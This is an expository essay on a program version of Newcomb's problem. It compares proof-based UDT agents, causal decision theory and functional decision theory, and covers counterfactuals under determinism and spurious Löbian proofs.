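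With `world_separate()`, the agent also needs to prove that `agent()` and `model()` return the same value. This is easy if `model()` is a copy of the agent's code, because both are deterministic and take no input. The agent can then suppose that `agent()` returns 1, derive that `model()` returns 1, and continue as before. Nesov calls the resulting pair of implications a "moral argument" for taking one box, meaning a statement whose proof justifies an action.

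The agent does not reach this conclusion about every predictor. Suppose `model()` contains a single instruction, to return 2. The agent can prove that the hidden box is empty whatever it does. One-boxing then pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes and the prediction is correct. If the single instruction is to return 1, the agent can prove that the box is full, so it takes both boxes for $1,001,000 and the prediction is wrong. The agent therefore one-boxes against a copy of its own code and two-boxes against a constant, although the world program's listing is the same in each case. This is good evidence that the derivation does more than repeat an assumption in the notation.

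Slepnev argues that the agent finds only one payoff for each act, as long as its system of arithmetic is consistent. The agent will return only one value, so one of its two suppositions is false. In logic a contradiction implies anything, which might seem to let the agent prove absurd payoffs for the act it doesn't take. Suppose the agent will return 1, but proves both that returning 2 pays $1,000 and that returning 2 pays $2,000. Then returning 2 leads to a contradiction, so given a long enough search, the agent could also prove that returning 2 pays a billion dollars. It would then return 2, which contradicts the assumption that it returns 1.

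In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a version that starts with the best outcome and works down. In Newcomb's problem, it would first look for a proof that one of the acts pays $1,001,000. Finding none, it would look for a proof that one of them pays $1,000,000, find one for one-boxing, and stop. They point out that nobody has to locate the agent in the program beforehand, because proving anything about the payoff already requires locating it. Their version needs a device that can tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general, so they present it as a definition of the best choice rather than a practical method.

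The derivation also requires a predictor that is certain to be right. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, there is no proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Soares and Fallenstein say that extending the method to such cases would require a way to assign probabilities given a logically false statement, and that no satisfactory one exists. The derivation therefore covers the perfect predictor in the program version, but not the fallible predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

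### Replacing the calls with a constant

A simpler agent could replace every call to `agent()` with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and return whichever number gave the higher payoff. With `world_shared()`, this gives $1,000,000 for 1 and $1,000 for 2, the same as the proof search. When a commenter asked what his algorithm added to this method, Slepnev answered, "Admittedly, not much." He had mainly wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider different choices.

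The methods behave differently when the predictor's program has a different name from the agent's. If the simpler agent replaces only the call to `agent()` in `world_separate()`, it leaves `model()` in place. If `model()` then returns 1, the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If `model()` is a copy of this simpler agent, the calculation never finishes, because the copy also has to run the world program, which contains another copy. Slepnev's agent avoids the loop because it searches for proofs about the programs instead of running them, and stops at a fixed proof length.

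Telling the simpler agent to replace `model()` as well would give it the dependence it is supposed to discover, so the original charge would apply in full.

### Identical code under another name

Suppose the predictor runs a word-for-word copy of the agent's code. The proof search needs only a proof that the copy's output matches the agent's, so it makes no difference whether the copy counts as the agent. What we call the copy shouldn't matter, since renaming a function throughout a program doesn't change what the program does.

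Identical text is also only the easiest case. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognize its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code. They also consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time, and so is clearly related to the agent without being a copy. A proof search can in principle handle equivalent programs that look nothing alike, but the limit on proof length then matters. One commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that even when two programs compute the same function, an agent with finite resources may be able to prove something about one and not the other. Whether the prediction depends on the choice, in this sense, can therefore vary with how long the agent can search.

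Causal decision theorists can compare a copy of the agent's code to a psychological twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such twins who must each decide whether to cooperate, and who know that they think alike. If one cooperates, this is good evidence that the other will too. But the twins have no contact, so neither twin's act causes the other's, and CDT advises each not to cooperate. On this view, because the copy is certain to return the same answer as the agent, the agent's choice is perfect evidence of the copy's answer but still doesn't cause it.

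Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case where treating every instance of a decision procedure as one's own seems to go badly wrong. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that. A defender of FDT could accept this result and treat the case as another Newcomb's problem, with the father in place of the predictor. The case still shows that counting equivalent code as one's own has consequences that a two-boxer need not accept.

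### Implications and counterfactuals

Slepnev's agent proves material implications. A material implication "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. For someone who stays home all day, "if I went out, I met the king" is true as a material implication, but it doesn't follow that they would have met the king if they had gone out.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that a person facing a major decision should consider, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington notes that those who treat ordinary "if" statements as material implications must regard counterfactuals as different and logically stronger. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept every line of the agent's proof and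 still deny that a one-boxer would have received $1,000 by taking both boxes.

Commenters on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* raised the same problem. One imagined a world that pays $1,000 if the agent returns 1 and $5 if it returns 2. Suppose a faulty source of beliefs leads the agent to believe that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1 and returning 2 implies $5. It returns 2 and gets $5. Both beliefs are true, the first because the agent did not return 1, but by acting on them the agent got $995 less than it would have by returning 1.

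Slepnev's agent avoids this error because it requires proof, and the proofs come from the world's code. But relying on provable implications can still produce wrong counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that always outputs "Low", in a world where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. It can be proved in arithmetic that this agent does not output Med, so it is also a theorem that if the agent outputs Med, the payoff is 3. Their procedure may therefore pick Med as the agent's best option. They write that it is "not at all obvious" that logical implication is the right way to formalize counterfactual reasoning. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs another agent and world in which one statement provably implies a second that is not, intuitively, a consequence of it.

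The procedure does not make the "Low" mistake when it evaluates its own options, because acting on the faulty proof would make the proof's conclusion about its behavior false. *Embedded Agency* discusses other misleading proofs, which arise from what an agent knows about itself. Slepnev says that his method explains only counterfactuals about oneself, and would fail badly if one agent used it to reason about another. This matters because the two-boxers' claim about the extra $1,000 is usually about someone else's choice. An observer who knows that the agent returned 1 can prove just as easily that returning 2 implies a payoff of $1,000 as that it implies $1,001,000.

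*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes the dispute as a disagreement about which possible world where the agent chooses otherwise is closest to the actual one. For a deterministic agent that returns 1, every such world is logically impossible, since its code cannot return 2. One-boxers consider the closest world to be one that preserves the match between `agent()` and `model()`, while two-boxers choose one that preserves what `model()` actually returns. Proving that the outputs match does not establish which of these facts to preserve.

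One response is that there is no fact about what would have happened. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* calls this view counterfactual nonrealism and attributes it to proof-based versions of UDT. The agent does not know what it will do, uses material implications to decide, and has no further question to answer. On this view, neither the two-boxer's claim about the extra $1,000 nor the one-boxer's claim that the money would have been lost is true. The essay acknowledges a drawback: one agent can't easily judge another's decision, because the implications that guided it become trivial to anyone who knows the outcome.

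The essayist came to prefer a different view, that an agent that had acted differently would have had different source code. This avoids having to imagine a fixed program returning something it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar change to FDT, in which the agent imagines using another decision function, and find that it doesn't help. The predictor examined the agent's actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function had behaved like the other one.

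Causal decision theorists have a related problem. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains that if the laws of nature are deterministic, two plausible claims about what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently seem to conflict. One is that no law would have been broken, and the other is that the universe would have begun in the same state. Giving up either is widely thought to cause trouble for CDT. So the two-boxer can't reject the one-boxer's counterfactual merely because it supposes something impossible about a deterministic agent.

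### From implications to a choice

Slepnev's agent turns its implications into a choice by finding the largest payoff that it can prove follows from an act, and performing that act. The derivation does not prove that this rule is correct, and a causal decision theorist could give the agent a different one.

The agent can prove an implication from `world_separate()` for each cell of the original payoff table without using the fact that `agent()` and `model()` match. For example, if `model()` returns 1 and `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is $1,001,000. An agent that applies dominance reasoning to these implications will take both boxes, even though it has the same world source code and accepts the same proofs as Slepnev's agent.

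One-boxers can point out that Slepnev's rule considers only outcomes that the agent has not ruled out, while the causal rule gives weight to outcomes that the agent knows will not occur. Before it decides, the agent can prove that the outputs match, so it can rule out the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, but it can't yet rule out either act. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in defense of FDT. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

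A causal decision theorist can reply that what an agent can rule out is a fact about its evidence. In Nozick's case of the inherited disease, even conclusive evidence would not make the choice of career affect who the father is. Nesov and Slepnev have shown that an agent can discover, without being told, that the prediction matches its choice. Their agent takes one box because its rule also treats that match as a reason for choosing, and two-boxers dispute that it is one.

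## How causal decision theory evaluates the same program

A causal decision theorist can recommend taking both boxes without using Drescher's rival program. The usual program, in which the predictor runs `agent()` itself, leads to the same advice if the theorist treats the two runs as separate physical events and asks what the second one causes.

### The two runs as physical events

Suppose the agent's code sits in a computer's memory. On line 2 the computer reads the code, runs it and stores the result. On line 7 it reads the same code, runs it again and stores the result somewhere else. Five variables describe what happens:

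- C is the stored code, which returns either "one box" or "two boxes".
- X1 is the output of the first run, the simulation.
- X2 is the output of the second run, the act.
- B is the content of the hidden box: $1,000,000 if X1 is "one box", and $0 otherwise.
- V is the payoff: B if X2 is "one box", and B + $1,000 if X2 is "two boxes".

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Here C and V each appear twice but are single variables:

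```
C --> X1 --> B --> V
C --> X2 --------> V
```

No arrow joins X1 and X2. They match because C causes both, just as the same payroll code produces the same tax figure in January and December. To a causal decision theorist, this looks like Nozick's inherited disease case, with the stored code in place of the gene.

Anyone who learns the value of X2 can infer C, X1 and B. But CDT evaluates an act by what it would cause, using an intervention, which sets one variable directly, leaves its causes unchanged, and recomputes its effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard method, in which do(X2 = "two boxes") means removing the arrow into X2, giving X2 that value, and following the arrows out of it.

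### Three interventions

Pearl's method does not determine which variable stands for the agent's choice. It could be the act, the stored code that produces the act, or the output of the function that the code computes.

Suppose first that the agent sets X2, and that the stored code in fact returns "one box". Setting X2 to "one box" changes nothing, so the payoff is $1,000,000. Setting it to "two boxes" leaves C, X1 and B as they were, so the payoff is $1,001,000. If the stored code returns "two boxes", the payoff is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. An agent that doesn't know what its code returns can give X1 = "one box" a probability *q*. As in CDT's calculation for the original problem, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

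Suppose someone sets C before line 2. One-boxing code makes X1 "one box", which fills the hidden box, and then makes X2 "one box", for a payoff of $1,000,000. Two-boxing code leads to $1,000. This calculation is valid under CDT because installing the code causes both outputs, so a programmer who follows CDT would install one-boxing code. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person who follows CDT would gladly accept a binding commitment to take one box, provided it took effect before the prediction. The timing matters because if the programmer replaces the code between lines 2 and 7, only X2 changes, and two-boxing code pays $1,000 more.

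The third candidate is F, the value of the agent's function itself. This value is a mathematical fact, just as it is a mathematical fact that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. In a graph for FDT, F has arrows to both X1 and X2. Setting F to "one box" gives $1,000,000, and setting it to "two boxes" gives $1,000.

| Variable set | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act, X2 | *q* × $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
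| The stored code, C, before the prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The function's output, F | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The last two rows agree only because both runs read the same stored code. Suppose the predictor used another computer, whose programmer had independently written identical code. Changing the agent's stored code would then not change the prediction, no matter how early the change was made, and two-boxing code would pay $1,000 more than one-boxing code. Setting F would still change both outputs. F also has no position in time, so a different value of F means a different prediction even after the computer has finished line 2.

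A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the listing, the shared code and the certainty of a match, and still recommend taking both boxes. The listing shows how the computer calculates some values from others, but not which values an agent should imagine changing when it compares its options.

### The CDT and FDT formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write both theories as rules about what to set. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G its graph, x its observations, V the payoff, and E the expected value. Each theory recommends the act a that makes the following quantity largest:

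```
CDT:   E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )
FDT:   E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )
```

ACT is the physical act (X2 in the graph above), and OBS is what the agent has observed. In the second line, FDT(P, G, x) names a variable in the agent's model. The variable stands for the output of the function the agent is computing, so it corresponds to F. The agent can have a variable for this output without yet knowing its value.

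The formulas also differ in how they use observations. An agent that follows CDT updates its probabilities on what it sees, while an agent that follows FDT sets a different variable, the output of its function given that observation. This difference has no effect in the program version, because `agent()` takes no input.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formulas to a predictor that is right 99% of the time. In the graph used by Carl, who follows CDT, his predisposition causes both his act and the prediction, as C causes X2 and X1. Setting ACT does not affect the prediction, so Carl calculates that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Fiona follows FDT, and her graph replaces the predisposition with the output of her decision function. When she sets that output to "one box", the hidden box is 99% likely to be full, for an expected payoff of $990,000. When she sets it to "two boxes", the box is 1% likely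 to be full, for an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Any version of CDT that treats the act as causally independent of the prediction will agree with Carl's result, whether or not it uses Pearl's method. Fiona's result requires arrows from a mathematical value to physical events. There is no established way to infer such arrows, so Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's formula has "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's.

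### Lewis's replica

The idea of a predictor that runs a copy of the agent is much older than Slepnev's listing. David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, discussed it in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He reduces Newcomb's problem to three conditions. First, the agent can take $1,000 or leave it. Second, the agent may also get $1,000,000, but nothing the agent does now affects whether that happens. Third, the agent gets the million if and only if a process that could be used to predict the choice produces a result that would warrant predicting that the agent leaves the thousand. The process can take place before, during or after the choice, and nobody has to form a belief about what the agent will do.

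Lewis writes that "the potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation". Someone could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation, and see whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, "a pattern of bits in a computer", beads on an abacus or marks on paper. The third condition then becomes that he gets his million if and only if his replica leaves its thousand.

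The program version fits this description closely. The first run is the replica's choice, the second run is the agent's, and no arrow leads from X2 to B. Lewis adds that another person in the same position can also serve as a replica, though perhaps a poor one. Two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other therefore face two Newcomb problems side by side.

Lewis nevertheless takes the thousand. He thinks this is rational however reliable the process is, and that a prisoner should betray a partner however alike they are and however certain they are to decide alike. His reason is that taking the thousand would not change whether he gets the million. The paper's purpose is to show that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same, and it offers little further defense of two-boxing. Still, it shows that a prominent two-boxer had considered a simulated replica, even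 a perfect one, and did not think it changed the case.

Leslie (1991), whose view Drescher compared to TDT, thought Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a double in another half of the universe who is certain to do whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only needs to throw a stone here. He says he "quasi-causes" the double's throw, which is not real causation but is just as good for getting things done. *Can you control the past?* similarly claims that if two deterministic software twins have exactly the same inputs, one can write on a whiteboard light-years away by writing on its own whiteboard.

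Lewis could agree that the double throws a stone whenever he does. The disagreement is over his word "regardless", which implies that the double would have done the same thing even if Lewis had acted differently. It is not obvious that this makes sense for two runs of one deterministic program.

### Does CDT suppose something impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT asks the agent to imagine something impossible. Suppose the stored code returns "one box". CDT's claim that two-boxing would have paid $1,001,000 requires the code to return "one box" on line 2 and "two boxes" on line 7. Fixed deterministic code with no input can't do that. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159 while the sum remains 7336.

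They also imagine questioning Carl after he has faced a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. He is glad he took both boxes, because he thinks he would otherwise have left with nothing. But if he had taken only one box and found it empty, the prediction would have been wrong, so Carl is imagining that a predictor he knows to be perfect would have failed on this occasion.

They use a story about Death to argue that this is a practical defect. Death has perfectly predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will kill him there. The man is now in Damascus, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost him $1,000. He values survival at $1,000,000. If he follows CDT, he holds Death's location fixed when he compares the cities. Let *q* be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. He values staying at (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 and fleeing at *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Whatever *q*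 is, he values the better option at $499,500 or more.

Now someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin whose result Death can't predict. Letting the coin choose the city would give him a real 50% chance of survival. This is worth $499,500 before the price of the coin, allowing for the 50% chance that he pays to flee. CDT therefore tells him that the coin isn't worth a dollar, and he goes to a certain death. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets examples of this kind wrong.

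Schwarz also denies that CDT supposes an impossibility. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine their decision function outputting one-boxing, not outputting two-boxing while their body does something else. This is a good answer for a person facing a fallible predictor, because we can imagine the person deciding differently and the predictor being wrong. It works less well for the program version, because the function that would return something else on line 7 has already run on line 2.

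A causal decision theorist must therefore suppose that something else differed between the two runs. Perhaps the code changed, or the computer made an error on line 7. Both are logically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that a cosmic ray could hit a calculator and change its output. If the calculator then displayed 3159, it would be malfunctioning, and the correct sum would still be 7336.

Defenders of FDT can object that a malfunction is not a choice, and that an agent considering two boxes isn't wondering what a cosmic ray would do. But an intervention doesn't have to resemble the usual cause of what it changes. A medical trial assigns a drug at random to find out what the drug does, although patients outside the trial don't get their medicine that way. Similarly, CDT overrides the act to find out what the act causes.

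### Acts that the past determines

The supposition also arises beyond computers, since an agent in a deterministic universe could have acted differently only if the past had been different or a law had been broken. *Decision-making under determinism* explains why this is awkward for CDT. An agent has no causal control over the past or the laws, so it should hold both fixed when it compares its options, but together they determine which option it will take.

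On Lewis's account of such suppositions, which Kment describes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the closest world in which someone acts differently has the same history as ours until the act or shortly before it. A small violation of our laws then makes the different act happen, and afterward our laws hold again. In the program version, the stored code corresponds to the past, and the rules by which the computer runs code correspond to the laws. CDT's intervention on X2 leaves the code unchanged and breaks the rules once, on line 7. The FDT objection would therefore count against a common account of ordinary counterfactuals as well as against CDT.

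However, the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that exploit small violations, including one that *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents as a refutation of CDT. In Kment's version, the bet is on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws determine that the agent will not raise its arm.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
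| Do not raise it | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

An agent that is certain of determinism knows that P is false if it raises its arm and true if it doesn't, so it will lose $1 by raising its arm and win $1 by leaving it down. But P concerns the past and the laws, so CDT holds its truth fixed and finds raising the arm better by $9 in both columns. CDT therefore recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that it is certain to win. In the program version too, the agent knows that two of the four cells never occur, but CDT's argument still relies on them.

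*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* does not accept Ahmed's intuition about this bet. It objects to one way of presenting the case, where the proposition is that the past causes the agent to lower its hand. That proposition implies that the hand goes down, so it may be within the agent's control. It does accept his intuition about another bet, in which an agent confident of some deterministic laws must either assert or deny them.

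CDT combined with Lewis's account never ranks asserting the laws above denying them, even though asserting them seems obviously right. Suppose the laws are true and the agent asserts them. On Lewis's account, denying them would have required a small violation of the laws, which would have made them false and the denial correct. If the agent instead denies the true laws, asserting them would have required a violation, so the assertion would have been false.

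Elga (2021) shows in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that the difficulty goes beyond Lewis's account. Let D be some deterministic laws, and let H be the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, implies that the agent now raises its hand. The agent has no influence over D or H, so suppose it keeps the probability of each the same whichever act it considers.

1. If it raises its hand, D can be true only if H is true, so the probability of D is at most the probability of H.
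2. If it does not, D can be true only if H is false, so the probability of D is at most 1 minus the probability of H.
3. Adding these gives a probability of D of at most one half.

An agent that is more than 50% confident in D therefore can't hold both D and H fixed. The same reasoning applies to the program version if we replace raising the hand with two-boxing and let D be "the computer runs the code correctly" and H be "the stored code returns 'two boxes'". An agent that trusts its computer has to let either the code or whether the computer runs it correctly vary with its act.

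Elga's main result is that no theory that values an option by its expected payoff, on the supposition that the agent takes it, can recommend both asserting D and always two-boxing in a Newcomb problem where the million depends on H. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) defends CDT by rejecting the proof's assumption that the agent evaluates both bets with the same probabilities. She treats the laws as a very accurate predictor. As an agent becomes more confident that it will do something, it also becomes more confident that the laws predict that action, so deliberating about different bets can leave it with different probabilities.

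Kment changes the theory instead. He thinks an agent should evaluate each option by assuming that the option is compatible with every fact the agent's decision doesn't affect. On that assumption, leaving the arm down wins Ahmed's bet. In a Newcomb problem where such facts guarantee that the prediction is right and that the box is filled accordingly, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. But if the agent is certain that no such facts determine its act, Kment recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

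For an agent that knows the listing and trusts the computer, the program version belongs to the first group. Kment's theory therefore recommends one box, without setting the output of any function or relying on backward causation. This recommendation depends on the program being deterministic, not on the same name appearing on lines 2 and 7. The theory would also recommend one box against Drescher's separate `model()` if the agent were certain that the two fixed pieces of code guaranteed a match. However, Kment has to give up dominance as a general rule.

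Other repairs stay closer to Lewis. Elga reports that Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) excludes combinations of acts and states that are inconsistent with the laws. In the program version, this would seem to remove the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two ways to deal with bets on the laws, one of which is to add impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals. A causal decision theorist who accepts this addition can't fault FDT merely for supposing impossible things.

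### Schwarz's criticism of FDT

FDT still requires a stranger supposition than CDT does. A computer error on line 7 would violate the computer's rules but could happen, whereas nothing that could happen to a computer would change the value of a mathematical function. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, concedes that a full statement of the theory needs accounts of counterfactuals with logically impossible premises and of when two algorithms are similar, and leaves both to future work.

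Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and thought this gap was serious. He notes that mathematicians suppose false statements, usually to refute them, and accept whatever follows. But every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies that the hidden box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

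His next worry is that an agent violates the rules of probability when it supposes that its function returns a value it does not actually return. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, but some of those elementary facts imply that the function does not return that value. The agent would then be certain of some statements and also certain that something they imply is false.

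It is also unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems would stay the same if it gave a different answer to Newcomb's problem, a question Schwarz raises. If they changed, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first worry well by treating the scenarios an agent compares as tools for making a decision, not as possible worlds. Under FDT's formula, the agent sets one variable and recomputes only what lies downstream of it, rather than deriving everything that follows from a false equation. In the listing, this means replacing both calls to `agent()` with the same constant, so the calculation never produces a round square. The question about other problems doesn't arise in the program version either, because `agent()` takes no input and gives only one answer.

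But this reply weakens the earlier objection to CDT. If a scenario is only a calculation on a model, CDT can hold X1 fixed and calculate the payoff for each value of X2. The mismatch between the two runs is then no more a contradiction than FDT's false value for F. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to rely on their other complaint, that CDT discards a dependence the agent knows about. A causal decision theorist will answer that the agent should discard that dependence because it is not causal. FDT also needs an arrow in its graph from F to the prediction, and Drescher asked what justifies that arrow.

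Schwarz doubts that FDT's better results settle the matter, because someone who can see a million dollars in a transparent box gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. One commenter on his post answered that if the predictor is perfect, nobody who follows CDT will ever see the million, so the situation is impossible. Schwarz replied that the predictors in his examples were very reliable but not perfect. In the program version the predictor is perfect, so the commenter is right that no agent ever collects $1,001,000.

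Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim of better results for FDT to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the problem at hand. Schwarz objects that causal decision theorists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He thinks the definition of fairness that would favor FDT is tailored to it.

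He also wonders why FDT needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood at all. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which is a possible kind of agent. In the graph, this amounts to setting C before the prediction, which gives the same $1,000,000 and $1,000 as setting F.

The agent would still need a reason to evaluate its act on line 7 as if it were choosing its code before line 2. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Schwarz thinks the right choice in a situation generally doesn't depend on how the situation came about. He accepts that an engineer might have good reason to build an agent that follows FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice correct for an agent already facing the boxes. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment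 from neutral premises in the related case of whether to pay a blackmailer.

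## What the agent knows about its own code

The program version doesn't state what the agent knows. Since `agent()` takes no input, any information it uses about its situation must already be in its code. There are four things that a writer might assume it has:

- its own source code
- the source code of the world program
- the fact that the predictor's routine returns whatever the agent returns
- enough computing time to work out what follows from the other three

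Whether it can tell the predictor's run from its own is a separate matter.

### How each kind of knowledge affects the choice

In `world_separate()`, the predictor runs `model()`, which has a different name from `agent()`. If the two are in fact equivalent, the proof-searching agent that Nesov and Slepnev describe takes one box, provided it has everything on the list.

Without the world program, the agent can't prove anything about its payoff. For all it knows, the predictor might run a copy of the agent's code or a single instruction to return 2, and the agent's choice depends on which one the predictor runs.

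An agent that has the world program but not its own source code can read `model()` but can't recognize it as its own code. It can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever `model()` returns, but not how much either act pays. The agent therefore has no proven payoffs to compare under Slepnev's rule, and if it falls back on dominance, it takes both boxes. If someone tells it that its output matches that of `model()`, it takes one box, even without seeing its own code.

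The agent also doesn't need its source code in `world_shared()`, where both lines call `agent()` by name. It therefore needs its source code mainly to discover that the outputs match when nobody has marked them as matching.

An agent cannot reliably discover that the predictor is running its code by checking whether the predictor's copy matches its own text. In episode 49 of AXRP, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist discusses programs that read each other's source code and cooperate only if the texts are identical, so one extra space stops them cooperating. An agent that used this test would miss a copy of itself with an extra space and would take both boxes.

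Having too little or too much computing time can change the agent's choice. An agent with too little may fail to prove that its output matches the predictor's. An agent with much more computing time than the predictor may work out the prediction before it chooses, and then take both boxes.

CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the agent knows about the match, because two-boxing always causes it to get $1,000 more. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) adds that playing the game many times would not change this recommendation, since a causal decision theorist already expects one-boxers to end up richer.

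FDT also assumes some self-knowledge. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares make the agent certain that it follows FDT, and keep this certainty fixed whatever the agent supposes. He presumes they have a reason but says they don't give it. An agent can know which function it computes without knowing what that function returns, and this causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

### Why the agent can't just run the world program

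An agent that has the world program might try running it to see what it pays. With `world_shared()`, this never finishes:

1. `agent()` starts `world_shared()` and waits for the payoff.
2. Line 2 of `world_shared()` needs a prediction, so it starts a second run of `agent()` and waits.
3. The second run of `agent()` starts a second run of `world_shared()` and waits.
4. Line 2 of that run starts a third run of `agent()`, and so on.

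No run ever returns a value to the run waiting for it. A faster computer would start each new run sooner but would still never finish, and any real computer would eventually run out of memory.

An agent can read its own code without causing this loop. Programmers can use a technique called quining to give a program access to its own complete text, which is finite even if running it would take forever. In a proof, the agent can treat the value of `agent()` as an unknown, like *x* in an equation, so it never has to run the function.

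The search for proofs also ends, because there are only finitely many texts up to any given length. But an alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10^170 different 100-character texts, so it is very generous to assume that the agent has enough computing time.

The limit on proof length usually prevents the agent from learning its own decision. The obvious way to prove what `agent()` returns is to trace everything it does, including its whole search, but that proof would be far longer than any the agent examines. However, a much shorter, indirect proof can exist.

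### Misleading proofs

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why an agent that knows its own decision in advance can't use EDT to evaluate the other acts. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own source code also knows what it will do. EDT calculates an act's expected payoff by dividing by the act's probability, which is zero for any act the agent is certain not to take.

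Allowing a small chance of hardware failure gives the agent's calculation an answer, but that answer reflects what could make the agent take an act rather than what the act would lead to. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the optimal act only if cosmic rays had damaged it. When it considers that act, it concludes that it must be damaged and that it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

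Once an agent that relies on material implications has proved that it won't take an act, it can prove that the act would pay any amount. *Embedded Agency* shows how this can lead to a bad choice even in a very easy problem.

An agent can take $5 or $10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to a higher payoff than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. It seems obvious that no such proof exists. But let P be the statement "taking $5 implies a payoff of $5, and taking $10 implies a payoff of $0".

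1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The payoff will then be $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent will not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as a material implication.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own formal system can prove this too.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
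6. So P is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

The proof contains no mistake, and both halves of P are true. The same thing could happen in Newcomb's problem. An agent that proved that it would take both boxes could also prove that one-boxing implies a payoff of $0. It would take both boxes because of this and get $1,000, and everything it proved would be true.

Slepnev's original agent has some protection, because it collects every proof up to its limit and would also find the ordinary ones. An agent that checks the shortest proofs first would also take the $10, because the proof that taking $10 pays $10 is easy. But this protection depends on the ordinary proof being short. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which he posted as cousin_it, Slepnev suggests adding a long calculation to the part of the world program that handles the better act. The ordinary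 proof must then include the calculation, which makes it longer, but the misleading proof can leave it out.

The post also describes an agent that acts on any valid proof that a separate program gives it. If that program looks only for proofs that favor the worse act, it can find one, and the agent will act on it. Requiring Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" to give only valid arguments would therefore not ensure good decisions.

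One commenter on the post proposed withholding the agent's source code and treating its output as an unknown. He thought this would work for Newcomb's problem, where the description already refers to the agent as "you". Withholding the code would prevent the agent from proving things about its own decision, but somebody would then have to mark every place in the world program where the agent's output occurs, which is the step Drescher questioned.

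### Random errors

The same commenter suggested giving the agent a small chance of changing its mind, so that it could never be certain what it would do. Slepnev replied that the result depends on whether the two copies of the agent share a source of randomness.

Suppose each run of the agent's code has a 1% chance of returning the opposite of what the agent intends, and the agent knows its intention. If the same random event flips both runs, the prediction and the act always match. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, whatever the agent intends.

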